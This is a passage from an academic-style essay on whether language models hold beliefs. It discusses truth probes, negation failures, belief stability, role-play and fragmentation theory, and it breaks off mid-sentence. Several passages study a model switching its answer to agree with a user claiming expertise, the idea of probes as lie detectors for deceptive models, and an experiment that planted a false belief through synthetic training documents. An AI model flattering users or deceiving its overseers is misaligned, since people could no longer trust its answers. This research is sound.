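The model was tested on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", which were not in the training data. The statement about the wife contains almost no information, but it refers to a man as "Alice's husband", and the first line identifies him as Bob. After this training, the model answered about half of the test questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. A model trained only on "The husband of Alice is Bob" got none right.

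The success disappeared when Ma and colleagues replaced the statement about the wife with "The name of Alice is Alice". Accuracy also fell as the names got longer, from close to 100% when they were one-token numbers to about 50% for names of two tokens and 10% for names of three. Some wrong answers came from a shortcut. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the answer repeats the name after "wife of", so the model sometimes answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

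It's also unclear whether the model had represented an identity. Ma and colleagues show that their task is equivalent, in a simplified one-layer transformer, to another kind of inference. If a model learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan, it may infer that Mike speaks Japanese too. It treats the two people alike because they share one answer. In the same way, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share the answer to "What is the name?". But two subjects can share an answer without being the same person. A model that transfers facts whenever two subjects have something in common might give David Guetta's birthplace to every other DJ. The experiment should therefore include pairs of different people who share a property, to check that their other facts stay separate.

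Other models have combined separate facts without writing anything down, but only with special help. Ma and colleagues report that Pengxiao Lin and colleagues got a model to link two facts it had learned one at a time by adding statements that map each thing to itself. Wang and Sun trained their redesigned model on statements such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", then asked for the value of Z. It achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718, while ordinary transformers failed. So transformers don't automatically work out what follows from everything they learn. A model trained on an identity may learn the identity but not what follows from it, even if it readily uses that identity once it starts to reason.

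### Whether reasoning reveals a belief or creates one

Suppose a model says that Jack Back is an actor when it has to answer immediately. When it can reason first, it writes that Jack Back is a name used by David Guetta, who is a DJ, and that Back is therefore a DJ. We might say that it believed all along that Back is a DJ and needed time to recall it, or that it formed the belief while writing.

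If the prompt contained neither the identity nor Guetta's occupation, and the model can do this reliably, both must have come from the weights. This makes the model different from Lois Lane, who couldn't work out that Clark Kent is Superman just by thinking about him, because she doesn't have that information. A model that can supply the identity by itself has connected the names somewhere, and it failed to use that connection in its first answer. This counts against the diagnosis of two unconnected representations.

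The conclusion that Jack Back is a DJ is harder to classify as recalled or derived. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't produce directly, and no more than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Reasoning also made the models' answers more consistent, so the gains didn't come only from more varied guesses. They conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find facts they already have. This is plausible for facts like the ones they tested, which take a single step and come straight from Wikipedia. But the training text may never have contained the fact that Back is a DJ, in which case the model had to derive it.

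We sometimes say that people believe a statement they have never considered. Someone who knows that their aunt was born in 1950 would agree at once that she was alive for the Moon landing in 1969, and most of us would say they believed it before we asked. If they needed ten minutes of arithmetic, we would more naturally say that they had just worked it out. Although the inference about Jack Back is just as short as the one about the aunt, a person who had the belief about the aunt would not give the opposite answer whenever they had to reply quickly. It seems more accurate to say that the model already believed that Back is Guetta, along with the fact about Guetta, and combined the two to form a new judgment about Back.

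To check that the model did combine them, we could replace "David Guetta" with "Tom Hanks" halfway through its written reasoning. If the model then answers "actor", its final answer depends on what it has written. If it still answers "DJ", the reasoning may have been unnecessary, and the model may already have had the fact about Back.

A model's new judgment also disappears with its written reasoning when the conversation ends, as a correction in a prompt does. A person who works out that Back is Guetta will usually remember it the next day.

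## Whether the model treats a statement as true

A model can represent Jack Back as a DJ without believing that he is one, for example when it processes a story in which he is. To attribute the belief, we need evidence that the model treats "Jack Back is a DJ" as true. Researchers have looked for this kind of evidence in models' activations by training probes to tell true statements from false ones.

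### How researchers train a truth probe

They start with statements whose truth they know, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They run each one through the model and save the vector at or near the last token, which can reflect the whole sentence. They then fit a classifier that predicts from this vector alone whether the statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a linear probe:

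p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the statement's vector, μ is the average vector in the training data, and w is the direction the probe learns, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a vector lies along w, the closer the probe's output is to 1. The output is 0.88 when w · (h − μ) is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2.

The probe's 0.88 need not be the model's own degree of belief, because training pushes the probe towards the researchers' labels, whatever the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts can be good, and they depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not what he believes.

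### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on OPT-6.7B, a model from Facebook, using 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that what it had learned applied to a new subject. The probes did fairly well.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B with similar results. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the probes' accuracies on scientific facts:

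| Layer (of 60) | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The probes did worse than chance (about 50%) on negated statements. The further training, which included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, helped only a little.

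Collin Burns and colleagues had published a different method in 2022, which doesn't need labels. It uses pairs of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives them, training minimises:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 produce a loss of 0.0001, so training favours extreme values even if the model is unsure. Worse, Levinstein and Herrmann found that on their data the probes learned only to detect which sentence contained the negation. A probe can get a loss near zero this way without any information about truth.

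Later results were more encouraging. As Poulis and colleagues recount, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found truth directions that carried over to other topics and sentence structures. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negated statements by proposing that models use two directions. In simplified form, a statement's vector is:

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements of both kinds. The other direction, t_P, also separates them, but the wrong way round if they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two, w = t_G + t_P. When we apply it to a negated statement, we get:

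w · (h − μ) = τ(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe's score has the wrong sign for every negated statement. For example, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2). The probe learns the direction (1, 2), while a true negated statement lies at (1, −2) from the average. The statement's score is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies it as false.

Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. Near that layer, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked nearly all false negated statements above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about a third of the variation related to truth. In the middle layers t_G became dominant, and the probes worked well on negated statements.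 So the two directions may be equally important only at one stage of the model's processing. This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers of an older model and more complicated probes.

The best layer to probe also depends on the statement. Probes could detect whether simple statements about cities were true from fairly early layers, but needed later layers for statements that required arithmetic or counting. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct changed the truth directions too. A researcher who compares two statements therefore has to use the same instructions for both and look at more than one layer.

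### Four standards for a belief

Even a probe that handles negation may be detecting something other than truth, such as whether people commonly believe a statement. Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers behind the negation tests, propose four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a state inside a model should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), using linear probes on models' main activation vectors and on single attention heads.

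| Standard | What it requires | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically, and rewording a statement doesn't change them | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | The same state marks truth in different domains | Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains |
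| Use | The model uses the state as it would use a belief in producing its output | Steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour |

Results were especially encouraging for attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes under some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism.

Accuracy is less helpful for rare names. Herrmann and Levinstein apply it only to claims that a model is in a position to know, just as we wouldn't test whether we had understood a foreign speaker by asking about quantum computing. A model may not be in a position to know that Jack Back is a DJ. If a probe marks "Jack Back is a DJ" as false, either the probe has failed or the model has a false belief, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

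To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, we need some idea of what else guides its answers, because that affects what we should expect when we change the state. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose what to take out in the rain. If we pushed its vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then chose a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that it had been using the state as a belief. But a deceptive model would also use true beliefs, and its answers would be different.

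Uniformity and use are also in tension. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others, but nearly all failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on every kind of data together worked there too, so a general truth direction did exist.

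They then changed the activations of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along different directions and measured the ratio of the probabilities it gave to correct and incorrect answers on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, an increase of about 5% in the ratio itself. The general direction lowered the log by 0.07. These effects are small, and factual questions may favour directions learned from factual data. Still, the state that best satisfies uniformity may not be the one the model uses. A probe trained on facts about people may be more useful than one that works everywhere for finding out whether a model believes that Back is a DJ.

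### Whether a belief survives alongside others

A model may support two statements equally strongly but hold one more firmly. For example, it might give similar probabilities to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" without having ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo less firm. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes measuring this difference by checking whether a belief persists given the other statements that the model doesn't reject.

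Researchers have trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither. Their training examples for "neither" were statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They treat a model as believing a statement if the most probable category is "true", disbelieving it if "false", and suspending belief if "neither". The third category helps with Jack Back, because without it a probe would have to classify "Jack Back is a DJ" as true or false even if the model had no view about him.

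The stability of a belief P is:

γ(P) = (number of other statements x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other statements x)

The stability of a statement P is the fraction of other statements x for which Pr(P | x), the probability that P is true given x, stays above a threshold t. The other statements are ones that the model believes or suspends belief about. The researchers estimate Pr(P | x) by probing the sentence "Given x, P." The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among all the statements that count as beliefs. If P stayed above the threshold for four of five other statements, its stability would be 0.8.

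Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, none newer than March 2025. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probability of a belief typically explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability.

They also checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" were consistent with one another. In the three-valued logic they use, for instance, "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be true than P itself. At most 0.21% of the pairs met every condition exactly, but most came close. Making the probabilities consistent typically required changing them by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so a near miss seems a better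 reason to call a model's coherence moderate than to deny that it has beliefs.

To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers matched pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities and had a simulated user challenge the model three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. But the evidence for many of the individual effects was weak, since the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations. It lay entirely above zero in 11 and entirely below zero in one.

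This measure would probably miss a Frege case, because it gives every other statement the same weight. Suppose a model believes that Jack Back is not a DJ, and would give this up only if it considered the statement that he is David Guetta. If there are 1,000 statements to consider, the belief still has a stability of 0.999. For our purposes, it would be better to look at how that one statement affects the belief.

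### Coherence between sentences or claims about objects

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence includes what they call semantic coherence. A model that believes "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also believe "the dog is to the left of the cup", because both sentences describe the same state of affairs. It is less clear whether "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" describe the same state of affairs, though Jack Back is an alias Guetta uses.

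A Frege case can be coherent if we require coherence between sentences, but not if we require it between claims about objects. The model can coherently accept the first sentence and reject the second, because they have the forms "a is F" and "b is F" and neither logically entails the other. But both sentences are about the same man, so the model has both affirmed and denied that he is a DJ.

We can also take account of how strongly the model believes that the names refer to the same man. Let G be the statement that Guetta is a DJ, B the statement that Back is a DJ, and I the statement that Back is Guetta. If G is true and B is false, I must be false. So anyone whose degrees of belief follow the rules of probability will satisfy:

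Pr(G) − Pr(B) ≤ Pr(G and not B) ≤ 1 − Pr(I)

Suppose a model gives G a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.2. The difference is 0.75, so its beliefs can be coherent only if it gives the identity claim I a probability of 0.25 or less. Lois Lane meets this condition because she is confident that Clark is not Superman. A model that was sure that Back is Guetta would fail it. If we required coherence about objects whatever the model believed about the identity, we would in effect be treating it as certain of I.

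This intermediate condition seems best for deciding whether a state is a belief. Anyone who understands "left" and "right" can see that the sentences about the cup and the dog say the same thing, but someone can understand both of Guetta's names without knowing they belong to one man. Lois clearly has beliefs about Superman, and a standard is too strict if it counts her not knowing that he is Clark Kent as evidence that she doesn't. Coherence about objects is still the right standard for whether her beliefs can all be true. Neither sentence-based version works for Kripke's Peter, though, unless we first separate his two uses of "Paderewski".

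The choice also affects how researchers train probes. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending Burns and colleagues' method to many related events, each of which can be expressed by several sentences. If researchers treated "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" as two ways of expressing one event, training would push the probe to give both the same reading. Matching readings would then be poor evidence that the model had connected the names. If the readings still differed, the model might have no belief about the event, or the probe might not have found it.

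### A test with two names

A test for a Frege case should therefore leave both names out of the probe's training. Suppose a model says that David Guetta is a DJ and denies that Jack Back is one. We could proceed as follows:

1. Ask about each man in several wordings and settings, to find out how steady the answers are. Also ask whether the two names refer to the same person.
2. Train a three-way probe on affirmative and negated statements about other people's occupations, with invented people for the "neither" category.
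3. Read the probe at several layers for "David Guetta is a DJ", "Jack Back is a DJ" and the negations of both. Do the same for Calvin Harris, another DJ, and for some new invented names.
4. Compare the readings with the model's answers. To check that the model uses the state, push the vector for "Jack Back is a DJ" towards truth and see whether the answer changes to "yes".
5. Give the model the text "David Guetta owns a lighthouse" and ask whether Jack Back owns one. Then push the vector for the first sentence towards falsehood and see whether the answer changes. Repeat this with Harris in place of Back.

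The choice of layers matters because the model may need two steps to judge the statement about Back, from Back to Guetta and then from Guetta to DJ. The reading might therefore become clear in a later layer than it does for the statement about Guetta.

The last step uses a new fact because the model may already deny that Back is a DJ. If so, its answer might not change even if a denial about Guetta transferred to Back. Nothing in the model's training should suggest that either man owns a lighthouse, so a change in the answer about Back but not about Harris would show that the model had connected the names Back and Guetta.

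If the probe marks "David Guetta is a DJ" as true, the other results would support different explanations:

| Reading for "Jack Back is a DJ" | Transfer from Guetta to Back | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | The model has connected the names and has the fact, but fails to use it in its answer |
| True | No | The model has stored the same fact separately under each name |
| Steadily false, unlike the readings for invented names | No | Two unconnected representations, as in a Frege case |
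| Steadily false, unlike the readings for invented names | Yes | The model has connected the names but contradicts itself about Back's occupation |
| Neither | No | A guess, or a failure to retrieve anything from the name |
| Varies with the setting | In some settings | Fragmentation |

The probe can't always distinguish a guess from a failure of retrieval, because it depends on the same activations as the answer. If "Jack Back" fails to activate what the model has stored about Guetta, there may be nothing for the probe to detect. To test for this, we could add a reminder, such as the title of one of Back's tracks. If the probe's reading changed from "neither" to "true", a failure of retrieval would be the better explanation, provided that the same reminder didn't cause the same change for an invented name.

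The transfer test shows whether the model connects the names while it processes the text, but not whether it stores facts about them together. To test storage, we could train the model to say that Guetta owns a lighthouse, then read the probe on the same statement about Back in a new prompt.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this whole test. Poulis and colleagues varied the complexity of statements and whether they contained a negation, Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth, and Dies and colleagues varied which other statements the model considered. None of these studies reports comparing truth readings between two names for the same thing.

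### Accepting a statement for a purpose

Suppose the test shows that a model treats "Jack Back is a DJ" as true. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that the model may accept the statement without believing it. They take this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom accepting something means treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, might accept that a client is innocent and plan the case accordingly, while privately doubting it.

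An accepted statement can meet all four standards: it can be true, fit with the lawyer's other assumptions, concern any subject and guide what the lawyer does. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each changes. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Standard truth probes can't distinguish the two because researchers train the probes on statements labeled as true or false, not as believed or merely accepted.

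We could adapt the test to address this by telling the model in one prompt that it is answering a quiz for fun, and in another that a festival will lose its deposit if Back turns out not to be a DJ, with the same evidence in both. Stakes can affect how sure people want to be before they say "yes", even if their belief stays the same, so we should look at the probe's reading as well as the answer. If only the answer changed, the model might just have become more cautious, but if the reading changed too, acceptance would be a better explanation. We should also check whether the reading changes when we add relevant evidence, such as a festival programme that lists Back among the DJs.

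Another approach is to see how widely a model applies a statement. In 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers gave Llama 70B Instruct the false claim that cakes are baked at 450°F. They then asked it to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. The model used the claim in its reasoning whether it had learned the claim from specially written training documents or read it in the prompt.

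This shows that the model could do more than repeat the claim. But the prompted model shows why such reasoning may not prove belief, since someone who accepts a claim for the sake of argument also works out what follows from it. The training documents may have produced something closer to a belief, because their effect lasts into new conversations. We could test this by telling the model that it no longer has to assume anything about oven temperatures and seeing whether it returns to the usual figure.

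### Whose belief the activations represent

A model may also represent what someone else believes. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. They ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B because the 3-billion-parameter models they tried could not track beliefs reliably.

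The researchers found two separate parts of the activations. One holds a colour without marking it as believed or real, and changing it affected answers about reality as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. The other, at the position where the model is about to answer, selects whose view the question is about. When the researchers copied this second part from a question about reality into one about Anna, the model answered "red", the real colour in its own text, rather than a colour from the other text.

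So a researcher who found "blue" in the first part could not conclude that the model believed the cup was blue. The same problem could arise with "actor" after "Jack Back" if the prompt mentioned someone who thought Back was an actor. Looking at the second part too would help, but even the "real" colour is real only in the text, because there is no actual cup for the model to have a view about. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states are beliefs.

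Other researchers have also read characters' beliefs from activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that linear probes on some attention heads in Mistral-7B could predict, with more than 75% accuracy, whether a statement was true according to the main character or to an all-knowing observer. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) studied 12 models and found that such representations were structured but sensitive to the prompt. If "self" in the first paper's title means an observer who knows all the facts of the story, we again learn what is true in the story, not what the model believes about the world.

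The same difficulty arises with truth probes. Probes trained on other kinds of truth also worked on the fictional truths in Ying and colleagues' data, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". But we wouldn't say the model believes Frodo existed. The probe may be detecting whether a statement is true in the setting it seems to belong to, such as the real world or a novel.

Pretending also makes it harder to tell whether a model treats a statement as true. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled true statements as lies because they went against the instruction. The standard score for this task, the AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing. With these labels, it would have been near 0 if their factual probes had consistently followed literal truth, and near 1 if they had consistently followed the pretence. It was about 0.55, so the probes did neither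 consistently.

On one view, a model is always playing some character. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes proposals that language models infer what sort of person would write a text and simulate that person. It also describes proposals that they group truthful characters together and untruthful ones together. The helpful assistant in a chatbot would be one such character. A quiz names no character, but the model might continue it as a well-informed or careless quiz-writer would.

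*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes to examine whether models treat what they say in a role as true. It compares false claims that people of the character's era believed with claims that were false even by that era's standards. For example, a model playing a medieval astronomer might say that the sun goes round the earth. If the probe marked this claim as true during the role-play, but not the other falsehoods the model made in the role, its readings would match the character's beliefs. If it marked both kinds of claim as false, the model would be saying things it didn't treat as true.

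We could try the same with Jack Back by asking the model to play a music journalist, a film critic and someone who has never heard of him. If the probe marked "Jack Back is a DJ" as true for the journalist and "neither" for the person who had never heard of him, it would be natural to attribute these attitudes to the characters. If the result stayed the same whatever role the model played, we would have more reason to attribute the belief to the model itself.

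## Attributing beliefs from behaviour across contexts

Researchers use truth probes to look for an internal state that carries a belief, but some philosophers think a believer needs no separate state for each belief. On their accounts, whether a model believes that Jack Back is a DJ depends on what it says and does across a wide range of situations, so one pair of conflicting answers is only a small sample of the evidence.

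### Between believing and not believing

Eric Schwitzgebel associates each belief with the dispositions that ordinary people would regard as typical of someone who has it. Someone who believes that Jack Back is a DJ will usually say so when asked, won't be surprised to see the name on a nightclub's poster, and may suggest Back to a friend who needs music for a party. A person with all these dispositions has the belief and a person with none lacks it, but many people are in between. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) discusses Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. Schwitzgebel calls her attitude "in-between belief" and argues that it is neither plain belief nor plain disbelief.

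Chalmers suggests treating some of language models' answers in the same way. If a model consistently gives the same answer, we have reason to attribute a belief to it, whether true or false. If its answer depends on the prompt, it seems to make different judgments at different times and to have no stable belief, though it may have beliefs relative to a context. So if Pythia-12B denied in every wording and setting that Back was a DJ, but didn't deny this of invented names, we could say it had a false belief about him. If it denied this in a quiz and affirmed it in a conversation about dance music, it would be in between.

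The label "in between" fits some conflicts better than others. Lois Lane has almost every disposition of someone who thinks Clark Kent can't fly, so she is not in between believing and not believing that he can. Her dispositions are mixed only if we describe her attitude to the man without choosing one of his names. A model would be like her if it steadily affirmed that Guetta was a DJ and denied that Back was one, and calling it in between would hide how definite each view was. The label suits a model better if its answer changes while the name stays the same.

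### Interpretation and charity

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett start from the whole pattern of behaviour and ask which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of it. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views about the world that would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. We therefore have to attribute beliefs and desires together. If an agent booking a DJ for a festival passes over Jack Back, we can say that it wants a DJ and believes that Back isn't one. But its behaviour would fit just as well if it knew that Back was a DJ and wanted the festival to fail.

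The machine-learning researcher Wilder points out that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. An interpretation is therefore useful only if we hold it to some standard of what a rational agent would believe. For Dennett, the standard is what the system ought to believe, given its purposes, information and abilities. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we interpret others as mostly right and mostly consistent. No person or model fully meets such a standard, so we have to decide how much error to allow.

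We can't use a fixed number of errors to decide which beliefs to attribute, because some errors are easier to explain than others. Suppose a model gives the right answers to 40 questions about Guetta and incompatible answers to the same 40 questions about Back. If we say the model takes both names to refer to one man, we have to attribute 40 contradictions. If we say it thinks they are two men, we attribute a mistake about identity and some false beliefs about Back, but no contradictions. Anyone who had never read that Back is Guetta could make the same mistake, so the second interpretation is more charitable.

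It stops working if the model also tells us that Back is Guetta. We then have to attribute a contradiction, or treat some of its answers as slips or guesses that don't express beliefs. We can easily accept a single slip, such as GPT-3.5 denying Walt Disney's date of birth just before stating it. But if we had to dismiss a third of a model's answers, the beliefs we attributed would hardly help us predict its next answer, and interpretationists attribute beliefs in order to make such predictions. So charity can allow quite a lot of error, as long as the interpretation predicts behaviour better than one that attributes fewer beliefs or none.

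### One believer with several maps

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, retells an example that David Lewis gave in 1982. Lewis had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. A model could get into the same position by affirming each of these statements in a different conversation:

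- David Guetta is a DJ.
- Jack Back is David Guetta.
- Jack Back is not a DJ.

Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been fragmented. Each fragment was consistent, and different fragments guided him in different situations. Egan imagines that Lewis would point across the street to show which way was north when he was on Nassau Street, and along the tracks when he was on the train. He would never act like someone who thought that Princeton had an impossible geometry, and it is hard to say how such a person would act. Egan therefore argues that putting all three beliefs into one inconsistent set doesn't help. Following Seth Yalcin, Egan compares a fragmented believer to someone who navigates with an atlas instead of a single map.

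A single consistent set of beliefs, in which Superman and Clark Kent are different men, fits everything Lois says and does. A single set also fits the behaviour of a model that always treats Back and Guetta as different people. We need to divide beliefs into fragments only when no consistent set fits all the behaviour, as when a model affirms all three statements about Guetta.

One fragment can guide what someone says while another guides what they do at the same time. Robert Stalnaker described a shrewd but inarticulate chess player, and in Egan's version the player makes expert moves while giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. Similarly, a language model agent might write in a chat that Jack Back is an actor while using a booking tool to hire him as a DJ.

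Elga and Rayo use an "access table" to show which information guides which behaviour. Each row pairs a situation in which the agent has to say or do something with the information immediately available to it there. In their example, Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H, but can't produce her name when asked who lives there. His table has an entry for the question about her and a blank for the question about the apartment. GPT-4's table would have a similar blank for the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, whom it failed to name as Tom Cruise.

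Elga and Rayo count false information as information too, so a table for the Guetta example could look like this:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Quiz question about "David Guetta" | David Guetta is a DJ |
| Quiz question about "Jack Back" | Jack Back is an actor and not a DJ |
| Conversation about musicians' aliases | Jack Back is David Guetta, who is a DJ |

If the model is trying to give correct answers, the table predicts that in a quiz it will answer "DJ" for Guetta and "actor" for Back. It also predicts that the model will call Back a DJ if the question comes up in a conversation about aliases, which we haven't yet observed.

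Saying which information a model uses for which task is more informative than saying that the model is in between believing and not believing. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but has a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. Another witness does the reverse. Both are confused about whether the culprit had a beard, but we can't predict what either will do unless we know which information each uses for which task.

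Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief if the table predicts enough of the dispositions that go with it, which returns to Schwitzgebel's clusters. They reject the simpler rule that someone believes whatever appears in any row. A model that called Back a DJ only when someone had just mentioned aliases would have few of the dispositions that go with believing he is one. If it also recommended him for parties and booked him for festivals, the quiz answer would look more like an exception.

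We could also leave the second row blank. If the model says "actor" whenever it has no relevant information, a blank would predict the same answer. The model would then be guessing, or failing to retrieve what it had stored, and would have no conflicting belief. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* makes a related distinction between fragmentation and another account of why thinkers have limited access to their information. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, assign each situation its own set of degrees of belief, which suggests a way to tell the two tables apart. A model that was 90% sure that Back was an actor should accept bets on it that a model with no information would refuse.

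Modes of presentation can serve some of the same purposes as an access table, because they also tie information to the conditions under which a thinker can use it. But an access table can also have separate rows for a quiz and a conversation, or for speech and action, even when the name used is the same. In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez (2021) accordingly gives fragments and mental files distinct but complementary roles.

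Egan adds that new evidence often changes some fragments and not others. If everything the believer learned changed every fragment, the fragments would grow increasingly alike, and it would be hard to explain how they came to differ. A model could therefore learn that Back is Guetta from a music magazine in its training text and apply this in conversations about music without changing its quiz answers.

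### Whether enough fragments fit anything

Suppose we ask a model 20 yes-or-no questions about whether this man is a DJ, ten under each name. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers. A model that always answered according to a single belief could produce only two of them, all "yes" or all "no", while one that had a separate belief for each name could produce four. If we had decided in advance to divide the questions by name, a perfect fit would be impressive, since answers chosen by coin toss would fit only about once in 262,000 attempts.

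But if every question can have its own fragment, all the million or so sets fit. Even two fragments are enough if we choose the boundary after seeing the answers, because we can put the questions that the model answered "yes" into one fragment and the rest into the other. The explanation is trivial because we can draw the boundaries wherever we like, and limiting the number of fragments doesn't change that.

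Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological and so neither describes nor explains what believers do. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* presents the problem as a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, calling them fragmented only restates the behaviour to be explained. If they are stored representations, the thinker's limited access to them explains the behaviour, and fragmentation adds nothing.

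Egan considers how to restrict fragments an open and urgent question. Elga and Rayo say the situations in a table should be narrow enough to account for most of the agent's behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically. This requirement rules out a separate row for every question, but it still allows a boundary drawn to fit the answers, so we need a further restriction.

One option is to require independent evidence for the boundary between fragments. Egan reports that some philosophers want fragments to correspond to the way a mind stores its representations. In a language model, we could look for a part of the activations that differs between quizzes and conversations, change it, and see whether the answer about Back switches from "actor" to "DJ". If it did, we would know what controls the answers, and a critic who still explained them by differences in access would be disagreeing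 only about words.

The other option is to test the boundary on new questions. If we divide the model's answers into those given in quizzes and those given in conversations, we can predict how it will answer in the next quiz. Dividing the questions by whether they got "yes" or "no" doesn't allow such predictions, because we can't classify a new question until the model has answered it. A successful prediction is therefore a good reply to the charge that fragments only restate behaviour. The fragments may still be only approximate. Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising as accounts of why people fail to draw conclusions, but also calls them a crude simplification.

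### Predicting many answers from one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made prediction the test of whether a model has beliefs at all. They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three settings:

- In the medical setting, the model read about a patient and decided whether to test for chronic kidney disease.
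- In the Werewolf setting, it read part of a game in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was the one.
- In the forecasting setting, it read about two conditions in a social science experiment and predicted which would produce the higher average result.

For each case, they collected 16 answers. Three were judgments of how likely something was, such as a probability between 0 and 1. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to vote a player out of the game. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number for each case, z, could predict all 16 answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assume:

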